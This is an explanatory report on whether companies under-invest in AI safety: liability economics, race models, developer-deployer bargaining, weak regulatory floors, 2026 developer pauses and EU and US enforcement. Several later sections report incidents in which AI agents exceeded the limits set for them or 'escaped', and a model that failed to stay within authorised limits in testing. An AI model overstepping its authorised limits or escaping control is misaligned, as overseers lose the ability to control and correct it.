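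Both studies fit the first premise, but neither observed what companies spend on controls. A company can omit a harm from a filing because the harm cost it nothing, because the cost was small for a company of its size, or because it failed to disclose something it should have. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, but it could still spend heavily on preventing them. Tesla's incidents happened even though it had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 per cent of them. Adding a warning to an annual report costs almost nothing, and companies often seem to do so in response to general concern about AI. Companies began to disclose a type of AI risk on 972 occasions. Only 6 per cent of these came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company, and 94 per cent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT.

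### What controls cost the company now

The second premise fails for the cheapest controls. The output filter would cost an airline of Ryanair's size about US$6,000 a year, which the airline would recover by preventing six or seven claims like those against the invented travel company. The company's own loss is reason enough to buy such a control, whatever the harm to others. The argument is persuasive for controls that take a lot of staff time, delay a launch or remove a useful feature.

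For a developer, much of the cost of safety research is computing capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a developer that divides its chips among customers, safety research and research on more capable models, so more safety research means serving fewer customers or improving the models more slowly. Gan starts by assuming that safety research gets 5 per cent of the chips, but this doesn't show what developers actually spend. Gan also cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on computing went to purposes other than serving paying customers. That developer could expand safety research a good deal without taking capacity from customers, but its next models would probably arrive later.

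A company pays for a control today but may suffer the loss years later, or never. Gordon and Loeb's model has only one period, so it leaves out this delay. A company that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year would value a €10 million loss five years away at €6.2 million, and its best spending in the example would fall from €1 million to about €0.6 million. Some discounting is reasonable, since the money could earn a return elsewhere. Discounting adds to under-investment only if the company discounts the future more steeply than society does, for instance because its managers expect to be judged on this year's profit.

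Companies can also reduce harm by using less AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes a breach more likely and more damaging. If more capable systems also get broader access to data and other software, and a breach would be costly enough, the company can do best by deploying a better AI system less widely.

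In Choi's model, a company that ignores harm to others also deploys AI more widely than is best for society. This makes safety budgets harder to use as evidence, because a company that took all the harm into account might cut its use of AI so much that it needed a smaller safety budget than before.

### Whether anyone else makes up the difference

Others can also help prevent a deployer's AI failures. A developer can train the model to make fewer errors before the deployer buys it, a customer can look up the refund rule, and governments and universities pay for research. Suppose the developer's training in the example lowers v from 40 to 10 per cent before the deployer spends anything. The deployer then does best to spend nothing, and the failure probability is still as low as society's best spending made it before. Help from others therefore narrows the gap in this case, but society would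 still gain if someone spent another €1 million, which would lower the probability to 5 per cent.

The developer may not provide that help either. In Tsoy's model, where several deployers compete, the developer may invest too little because the fees it receives don't cover the full benefit of its safety work. The people affected can't always protect themselves. A passenger is unlikely to check an answer that sounds right, and a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image had no chance to prevent it.

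The third premise is probably strongest for basic safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that such research has large upfront costs and its results spill over to companies that didn't pay for it. If a developer spends years finding a new way to make models safer and then publishes the method, its rivals may be able to use it for free. This gives every developer a reason to leave the work to someone else. The argument applies less to routine improvements in a company's own product, and it rests on general economic reasoning rather than a measurement of how much research goes undone.

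Estimates for the most extreme risks suggest a very large shortfall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that the world spends close to zero per cent of its economic output on AI safety and alignment research (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). In its model, society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid human extinction from AI, even at the low probabilities of extinction that it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

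The 10 per cent figure is what society would pay to remove the risk completely, which no known amount of spending can do, so it is not a recommended budget. In the €40 million example, society would pay up to €16 million for a guarantee against failure, but the best budget is only €3 million because each further euro buys less safety. Both estimates also depend on a probability of catastrophe that nobody can measure well. They make it plausible that the world spends too little on this research, but they are little help in deciding how much a particular company should spend on a particular system.

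### How companies miss their own optimum

Everything so far assumes that a company knows its own risks and acts on them. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probability of a failure, and their model leaves out conflicts between senior managers and the head of security. Both problems could make a company spend less than its own interest justifies. The evidence on how often this happens with AI is mostly opinion. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?*, which draws on a 2023 survey, 11 of 13 experts were reluctant to agree that companies invest adequately, and one suggested that some companies underestimate the risks.

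Rare losses are hard to estimate from experience. If a failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, about 82 per cent of companies will go ten years without one. A manager who relies on that record will put the risk near zero. Managers at the other 18 per cent may well overestimate the risk, so experience would lead most companies to spend too little on controls and a minority to spend too much. In the worked example, a company that believed v was 10 per cent when it was 40 per cent would buy no controls, and its expected cost would be €4 million instead of €3 million.

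*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an organisation can't tell what its agents' controls are worth if its records are too poor to reconstruct what the agents did. Similarly, MIT Sloan Management Review says companies that spend very little may find no problems because they aren't looking for any. The lack of known problems then seems to justify the low spending.

A successful control also leaves little to show for its cost. In the example, the €1 million control raises the chance that nothing goes wrong from 60 to 80 per cent, so a single quiet period is weak evidence that the money did any good. Five quiet periods in a row would be about four times as likely with the control as without it, but a manager looking for savings may not wait that long, and the system will probably have changed in the meantime. Filters and permission limits do record what they block, which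 helps, though some of the blocked messages or actions would have been harmless.

The manager who decides on a control may not be the one who bears the loss if the system fails. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date bears the whole burden of a two-month review. If the system fails two years later, the loss may fall on the legal department, and the manager may have changed jobs. In the worked example, a manager who bore the full cost of controls but only a quarter of the company's loss would buy none. The bypassed reviews in EY's survey fit this explanation, though people could also have bypassed them because they were needlessly slow.

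The same conflict can push spending too high. A head of security who takes the blame for every failure and none for a late launch has reason to demand more controls than the company needs. A company could reduce both problems by judging the two managers on the combined cost of the controls and the losses that follow. This is difficult because the losses may come long after the company pays bonuses.

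## How competition and the supply chain change spending on safety

Companies also consider their competitors when choosing safety controls. Competition plausibly lowers safety among developers racing to release the most capable model, because a developer that stops to test its model can lose customers to one that doesn't. But most organisations are deployers, and competition among deployers can push their spending on safety above what would be best for their own industry.

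### The race argument

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and describes a collective-action problem, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and their relative positions stay about the same.

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Two more months of testing would cost each €10 million and spare it €30 million in expected losses, a net gain of €20 million. But if only one tests, it loses €40 million of profit to the other, which releases first.

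| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Gains €20 million | Loses €20 million |
| Developer skips testing | Gains €40 million | €0 |

Each developer earns more by skipping tests whatever its rival does, so both skip them, although each would be €20 million better off if both tested. They under-invest by their industry's benchmark, even without counting harm to the public. The result depends on how much business a developer loses by delaying. If only €15 million moved to the faster developer, each would do better by testing whatever the other did. The race argument is therefore strongest where customers move quickly to the newest model and rarely switch back.

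*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several of the more detailed models of this race that economists have built. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large reward for arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of it to speed. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that share the risk of a disaster. The companies can keep racing indefinitely if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Companies find it harder to hold back together when each can hide how capable its systems are.

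Experts mostly support the argument, though some disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. One anonymous comment predicts that market forces will push companies to release models even when they know that serious harm is probable. Another suggests that developers could easily slow the race, because they will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the resulting backlash. According to TechTarget, unsafe deployment under competitive pressure was among the study's most concerning risks. However, it was not among the five risks that, even with improved safeguards, the experts still gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

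### A race in the laboratory

Experiments on this question are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an invented AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, so players did not know when it would end.

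The researchers had expected that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that each player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60 per cent.

In the clearest of the other patterns the researchers found, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, but this result is fragile, because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another.

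Both patterns need a new experiment to confirm them, because the researchers found them only after their original predictions failed. The experiment also can't show that competition lowers safety, since every pair competed under the same rules and nobody played without a rival. It offers modest support for the narrower claim that one competitor's risk-taking encourages another's.

### How competition affects deployers

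In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it to run their chatbots. The developer first decides how much safety training to give it, then negotiates a fee with each deployer separately. Each deployer then decides how much safety training to add and, after that, how much to sell. Every company tries to maximise its profit and anticipates how the others will respond.

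A deployer's cost per sale is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the total safety training behind the deployer's version of the model, counting the deployer's own training and the useful part of the developer's. The cost that remains however much training the model gets is a, the size of the accident costs that training can reduce is b, and β is how quickly those accident costs fall as training increases. When β is 1, doubling the training halves them.

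The deployer keeps adding training until the next example would cost more than it saves. This brings the total to

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of one more training example and A is how strongly the deployer's profit responds to its cost per sale. When β is 1, k is the square root of bA/λ, so accident costs four times as high would double the training. The developer's work counts towards k. If the developer does more, each deployer does less and the total stays the same, unless the developer goes past k by itself.

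Competition affects the result through A. A deployer with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other deployers. Substitutability measures how closely their products compete, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical products). With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.8, Tsoy's formulas imply that for every €1 of profit a deployer gains from safer AI, its four rivals together lose about €0.73. The industry gains only about €0.27, but the deployer bases its decision on the full €1. With β at 1, the deployers reach about 1.9 times the level of training that would maximise the industry's profit.

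Tsoy also calculates a market-welfare optimum, which adds the value customers get from the products beyond what they pay. This optimum is higher than the industry's because customers gain when lower costs reduce prices. The five deployers still exceed it by about 9 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of deployers. It holds the developer's training fixed and assumes that the deployers' own spending sets the total.

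| Number of deployers | Training relative to the industry optimum | Training relative to the market-welfare optimum | Training relative to a market with two deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 1.17 | 0.62 |

The last column partly supports the common claim that competition lowers safety. With more competitors, each deployer sells less, so a safer chatbot saves it less money. In a market with five deployers, each chatbot gets 20 per cent less training than in a market with two, and the accident costs that training can reduce are about 25 per cent higher per sale. Yet the industry as a whole would profit from even less training. Both optimums fall as the number of deployers grows, and they fall faster than the amount of training deployers actually do.

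Deployers' training exceeds the market-welfare optimum only if their products are also close substitutes. If the substitutability of the five deployers' products were 0.2 instead of 0.8, their training would be about 13 per cent below that optimum.

The model also assumes that a company's accidents benefit its rivals, because the company's costs rise and it sells less. In the invented example of the travel company with the refund chatbot, rivals instead lost US$40,000 a year when customers stopped trusting chatbots in general. If customers blame the whole industry for one company's failure, the industry has reason to want more safety than each company would choose alone, and Tsoy's result could reverse. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry, and the model includes no data to settle the question.

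### Why the developer may spend too little

One developer's safety training can benefit every deployer, so it is often the cheapest way to make all of their systems safer. But the developer has difficulty getting paid for it, because it negotiates fees after it has spent the money, when deployers have no need to cover the full cost.

Suppose further training would cost the developer €300,000 and save five deployers €100,000 each, or €500,000 in total. If the developer can capture only half of those savings in fees, it gets back €250,000 and doesn't do the training. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid for the work, but in the model each one negotiates alone.

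This doesn't always make the final systems less safe. If the deployers add their own training, they bring the total up to k anyway, and the result is mostly waste, because five companies pay for work that one could have done for all. The shortfall affects safety when the developer's training sets the total and its bargaining power is weak. With the same five deployers and a subscription fee, the developer spends less than is best for the industry if it captures under about 27 per cent of the deployers' gains. Above that share it can spend more than is best, because deployers will pay for an advantage over one another.

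Tsoy finds that developers invest more in safety when they charge a subscription fee than when they charge for each unit of text the model processes. Charging per unit discourages use, while a subscription doesn't.

Tsoy extends the model informally to several developers and finds that competition between them lowers their fees without changing the level of safety. This is weak evidence against the race argument, which assumes that developers gain by releasing an AI model first, because developers in the extension gain nothing by doing so.

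### What market welfare leaves out

Tsoy's measure of market welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. If a chatbot's wrong answer leads a traveller to pay for a hotel, the measure includes the mistake's cost to the company but not the hotel bill, and it counts the traveller as a satisfied buyer. So even if deployers do more on safety than is best for market welfare, as Tsoy finds they can, they may still do less than is best for society.

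An appendix to the paper adds the missing harm, customers' uncompensated losses, and a fairly small amount of it reverses the result. With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.8, deployers do too little safety training once these losses exceed about 22 per cent of their own accident costs. The invented travel company's customers lost US$285,000 a year, while the company lost US$50,000. At that ratio, deployers would do only about 45 per cent of the training that is best for everyone in the market.

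These figures assume that training can reduce all of the harm to customers. If some harm remains however much training a model gets, making the model safer also increases that remaining harm, because products become cheaper and more popular. This lowers the best level of training.

The model also excludes catastrophic risk. More training data may not reduce the risk of an AI system helping someone build a weapon as predictably as it reduces everyday errors. A company that would go bankrupt after a disaster also wouldn't bear the full loss.

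### How a weak safety floor can backfire

If deployers do too little about safety, a government could set a minimum safety level for the systems they release. But such a minimum can make those systems less safe, according to a model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

The basic model has one developer and one deployer, who agree how to split the revenue before either works on safety. The developer brings the system to some level of safety, and the deployer can then raise it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The example here assumes an equal split and one unit of revenue for each unit of safety.

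Without a floor, each company contributes 0.25 and the final level is 0.50. Each gets revenue of 0.25, pays 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875. The developer has good reason to contribute, because if it did nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25 and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125.

Now suppose the government requires the deployer's finished system to reach 0.49. If the developer does nothing, the deployer has to supply all 0.49. This costs the deployer 0.240 and brings in 0.245 in revenue, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also collects 0.245 and spends nothing. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety.

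| Rule | Developer's contribution | Deployer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

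The floor of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly, but a floor of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. In this example, every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floors lower safety, as long as costs follow this pattern. In a version with three deployers in different fields, a floor on the deployers reduced safety in two of the three fields.

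In the last row of the table, strict floors on both companies double the level of safety and raise both profits. Each company gains when the other does more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. If the developer delivered 0.50 and the law required nothing further, the deployer would add only 0.25 and keep the saving. A legal floor makes the promise binding, which could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

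Weak floors don't backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining, and two features seem to matter most. First, Laufer's deployer adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so the final level falls if the developer does less, and a floor removes this penalty. Tsoy's deployers make up for whatever the developer leaves undone until the total reaches k, so a floor below k requires nothing new from them. Second, the companies in Laufer's model fix their shares in advance, so the developer can leave work to the deployer without being paid less. In Tsoy's, they negotiate after the developer has trained the AI model, and deployers who face higher costs pay the developer a lower fee.

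In Tsoy's model, a minimum training requirement for deployers changes nothing if they already meet it, and raises total training if they don't. A minimum for the developer never reduces total training either, though deployers may cut their own training in response. Very strict minimums can lead deployers to give up AI or the developer to leave the market. Tsoy also finds that moving some of the deployers' existing liability to the developer has no effect on safety, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees.

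Which model is more realistic depends on contracts and skills. A small travel agency that pays a published price and can't retrain the AI model differs from the deployers in both. A floor might lead it to add a filter, hire staff to check answers, or drop the chatbot. Neither model uses data on actual companies, so neither can show how often weak floors backfire. But they give regulators a reason to watch what developers do when a new rule covers only deployers.

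### Anthropic's revised commitment to pause

Neither model describes developers racing each other, so the best available evidence on racing is what developers do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy for managing risks as its models become more capable. An earlier version committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

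This is probably the clearest sign of competitive pressure among the developers' decisions in 2026, because the new condition depends on how close competitors are. In the invented race, a developer that promises to test regardless of what its rival does will lose €20 million if the rival skips testing. A promise that applies only when the developer is well ahead avoids that loss. But it also stops applying when the race is closest, which is when, according to the race argument, developers are under the most pressure to cut back on safety.

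A reasonable defence of the change is that if a careful developer stops while a less careful one continues, the public may be no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over how others behave. Its weakness is that every developer can use it at once, since each can regard itself as the careful one.

The revision shows a change in what Anthropic was willing to promise on its own, but not that the company now spends less on safety. A company can drop a promise to pause and still hire more safety researchers, and the rewritten policy also introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports.

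### The pauses of July to September

Several months later, developers did pause some of their work. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after safety incidents in which AI agents exceeded the limits set for them. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

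OpenAI went further in September and paused other training and testing that let its most capable models use software tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models...* (2026) that training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards. After a model planned for public release in October did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, OpenAI then shelved it, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

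OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release while its competitors were still launching models. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the race argument, that competition makes it impossible for any developer to stop.

The pauses all followed incidents, so they are compatible with a weaker form of the argument, in which competition makes developers slow to act until a failure raises their own expected losses. A developer whose agents have just broken out of their limits faces possible lawsuits, new rules and further failures, so it may itself lose more by carrying on than by waiting. In the invented race, if the losses that testing could prevent rose from €30 million to €60 million, testing would be worth €50 million to each developer after its cost. Both would then test, even though the slower one could still lose €40 million of business. The pauses also fit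 Fudenberg and Koh's result, since the incidents may have convinced developers that the shared risk was too high for a race.

Timing may also have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back during the summer, so each probably lost less ground to the other than if it had stopped alone. There are no published figures on what the pauses cost or how many customers left because of them, so it is hard to tell whether competitive pressure was weak or the companies accepted a large loss.

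### The calls for a coordinated slowdown

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI summarised the essay in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, posted "Dario is right".

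The companies' choice of what to do alone matches the race argument's prediction. A developer that admits evaluators spends some money and gives up some secrecy, but it can go on training models at full speed. Slowing down would hurt it much more if others carried on, and Amodei asked for coordination on that step. Companies that share a collective-action problem can be expected to want a rule that binds everyone, just as both companies in Laufer's model gain from strict floors.

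Outside evaluators could also make a later slowdown easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two competing companies to hold back, because neither can be sure the other is keeping to the same pace. An evaluator with access to both companies' systems could reduce that doubt, provided the companies trusted its reports.

The companies' calls for a slowdown may have less flattering explanations. A slowdown that holds every company in its current position would benefit the leaders, and agreeing with an essay doesn't commit a company to anything. The statements would be stronger evidence if the companies accepted limits that outsiders could verify and that delayed a valuable product.

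Support for a slowdown was also incomplete. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, which suggests that he thinks individual companies can judge when to wait. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, Associated Press, 2026), and the White House accord that leading technology companies signed in September is voluntary. A developer that slowed down would therefore still have to rely on its competitors' promises.

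## When legal duties, liability and insurance change spending

A law can replace voluntary promises with a duty that binds every competitor. Legal duties apply before anyone is hurt. A company must test its system or restrict what the system can do, and an authority can punish the company for failing to do so even if nothing has gone wrong. Liability applies afterwards, when a company has to pay the people its system has harmed. An insurer that expects to cover those payments has a reason to demand controls in advance.

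### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will obey a legal duty if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) exceeds what it saves by disobeying. In the worked example, spending €1 million on controls is best for the company and €3 million is best for society. Suppose the law requires €3 million. Complying costs the company €2 million more and lowers its own expected loss by €1 million, so it saves a net €1 million by ignoring the law. To change the company's choice, the fine must exceed €2 million if the authority catches half of offenders, €20 million if it catches one in 20, and €100 million if it catches one in 100.

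Authorities often learn about weak controls when a system fails. With €1 million of controls, the example's system has a 20 per cent chance of failing, so a 5 per cent chance of detection would mean that one failure in four leads to an investigation. The company could then avoid fines by having fewer failures, without meeting the standard. If the fine were €20 million, its best option would be to spend about €1.4 million, which would still break the law. It would comply only if the fine exceeded €22.5 million.

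Many companies obey the law without doing this sum, because their managers want to act lawfully or fear bad publicity. Besides imposing fines, authorities can order a company to correct a system or stop using it. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that correction orders will outnumber large fines in the first year of European enforcement, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. If switching off the system would cost the example company €25 million in business, a 5 per cent chance of such an order would be enough to make it comply.

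### The EU's AI Act

The duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, take effect in stages. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) postponed some of these duties and added others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains the new timetable.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Applies from | Maximum fine |
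|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as social scoring | Developers and deployers | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Document general-purpose models and, for the most advanced, reduce large-scale risks | Developers | August 2025 (fines possible since August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes | Developers and deployers | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
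| Avoid systems that make intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Developers and deployers | December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Control high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Developers and deployers | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Control high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Developers and deployers | August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

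For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, a €15 million fine would not be enough to make the example company spend €3 million. Its turnover would have to be above about €667 million for the 3 per cent limit to exceed €20 million.

For smaller companies the limit is the lower amount, which makes deterrence much weaker. A company with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €1.2 million, so the authority would have to catch it more than 80 per cent of the time to deter it. The lower limit protects small companies from ruinous fines, but it also means fines alone can't make some of them buy expensive controls.

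The EU can also raise the chance of detection. Engineers and contractors can report anonymously to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, and stay anonymous while answering its follow-up questions. This could help a lot, because an employee may know long before a system fails that nobody runs a required test. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves, and it won't help people who never learn that an AI system harmed them. If these channels doubled the chance of detection from 5 to 10 per cent, the fine needed in the example would halve to €10 million.

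The new ban on intimate images addresses a harm that falls almost entirely on people who are not customers. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that the ban can apply to a general-purpose image generator even if its developer never intended such use. The developer breaks the law if its safeguards are inadequate and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce these images without significant technical changes. Adequate safeguards should reflect the state of the art and demonstrably work, so developers may have to spend more as better controls appear. The firm doubts that a line in the terms of use would be enough.

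Deployers break the EU ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so what counts as adequate is still partly undecided.

### The postponed duties

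The EU AI Act's high-risk duties would probably raise deployers' spending more than the rest of the Act, but most deployers don't have to meet them yet. These duties take staff time because, under the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), a company that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, must follow the supplier's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

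The Omnibus postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If the figures in the worked example are yearly, delaying a €3 million standard by 16 months saves the company about €1.3 million and increases the expected harm to other people by €4 million.

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. This is a fair point, since companies that have to meet an unfinished standard may buy the wrong controls. But the delay also penalised companies that had prepared early, because they paid for controls at least a year before their rivals had to. Companies that expect another delay have good reason to wait. The Omnibus is meant to prevent this by setting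 fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are finished.

The transitional rules also give companies a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Legal 500 warns that a later redesign would end the exemption, so a company could put off an improvement, possibly including one that made the system safer, to avoid having to meet the full rules.

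### Enforcement in the first four months

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order corrections and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests covered model security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

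By early December the Commission appeared not to have fined any model developer under the Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies over the summer's incidents, in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act has exemptions for research, so it may be hard to show that an incident during internal testing broke the law.

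Companies will judge the chance of a penalty partly by these early cases. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes researchers and campaigners who argue that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which joined that appeal, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Commission also faces political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". If companies think such pressure will make the Commission reluctant to fine American developers, the maximum fine will deter them less.

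### Whom the US state laws bind

Several US states have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act applies to a similar group from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's law also requires audits.

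These laws may not raise spending much at companies that already do what they require. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and note that most such efforts were voluntary. The fines are also small. California can impose up to US$1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties. New York's limit is US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones. If each violation saved a developer US$5 million, neither state's fines would deter the developer, even if every violation were caught.

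The laws could still work by generating publicity and by making a developer's own promises enforceable. But a developer that can be fined for breaking its published framework has a reason to promise less. Such a law makes it riskier to commit, as Anthropic once did, to pausing if safeguards are inadequate. Audits help in a different way, by raising the chance that someone outside the company discovers a breach. If an audit caught half of all offenders, the fine needed in the worked example would fall from €20 million to €2 million.

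Most deployers fall outside all three laws. A travel agency that uses another company's model for its refund chatbot has not trained a frontier model, so these states do not require it to have a safety framework. It would also have few duties under the AI Act, because answering refund questions is not on the high-risk list. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that chatbots must now identify themselves as automated. Complying costs almost nothing, and even with such a notice, Jake Moffatt would not have known that Air Canada's chatbot had the refund rule wrong.

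### Whether duties raise spending or produce paper

There is little published evidence on how AI laws have changed safety budgets, so compliance with an EU disclosure rule is only an indirect sign. Developers have had to publish summaries of their training data since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for failing to do so until a year later. Mondaq reports that the Commission then wrote to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined its informal talks on compliance. This fits the deterrence calculation, in which a duty without a penalty gives a company no financial reason to act. It does not prove that the companies held back because there were no fines, since models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

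Other duties have clearly changed behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after mine operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. But they also describe a disclosure rule that seems to have produced mostly paperwork. Before 2011, US companies that warned investors about cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings contained useful information. That year, guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission led companies to include such warnings regardless of their actual risk, and the link with later breaches weakened.

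The two rules probably had different effects because they made companies report different things. A mine's safety record shows what happened at that mine, and the operator can improve it only by having fewer violations or accidents. A general warning about hackers is true of nearly every company, and lawyers can write one without anyone spending money on security. A duty to report how many wrong answers a chatbot gives in a random sample would be more like the mining rule, while a duty to state that chatbots can make mistakes would be more like the cybersecurity guidance.

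In at least one respect, the AI Act has become easier to comply with on paper alone. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support that understanding, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. A company could probably comply by giving staff a short online course, even if few of them remembered it. The old rule was also vague, and the EU had evidence that it burdened small companies, so the change may not have reduced safety much.

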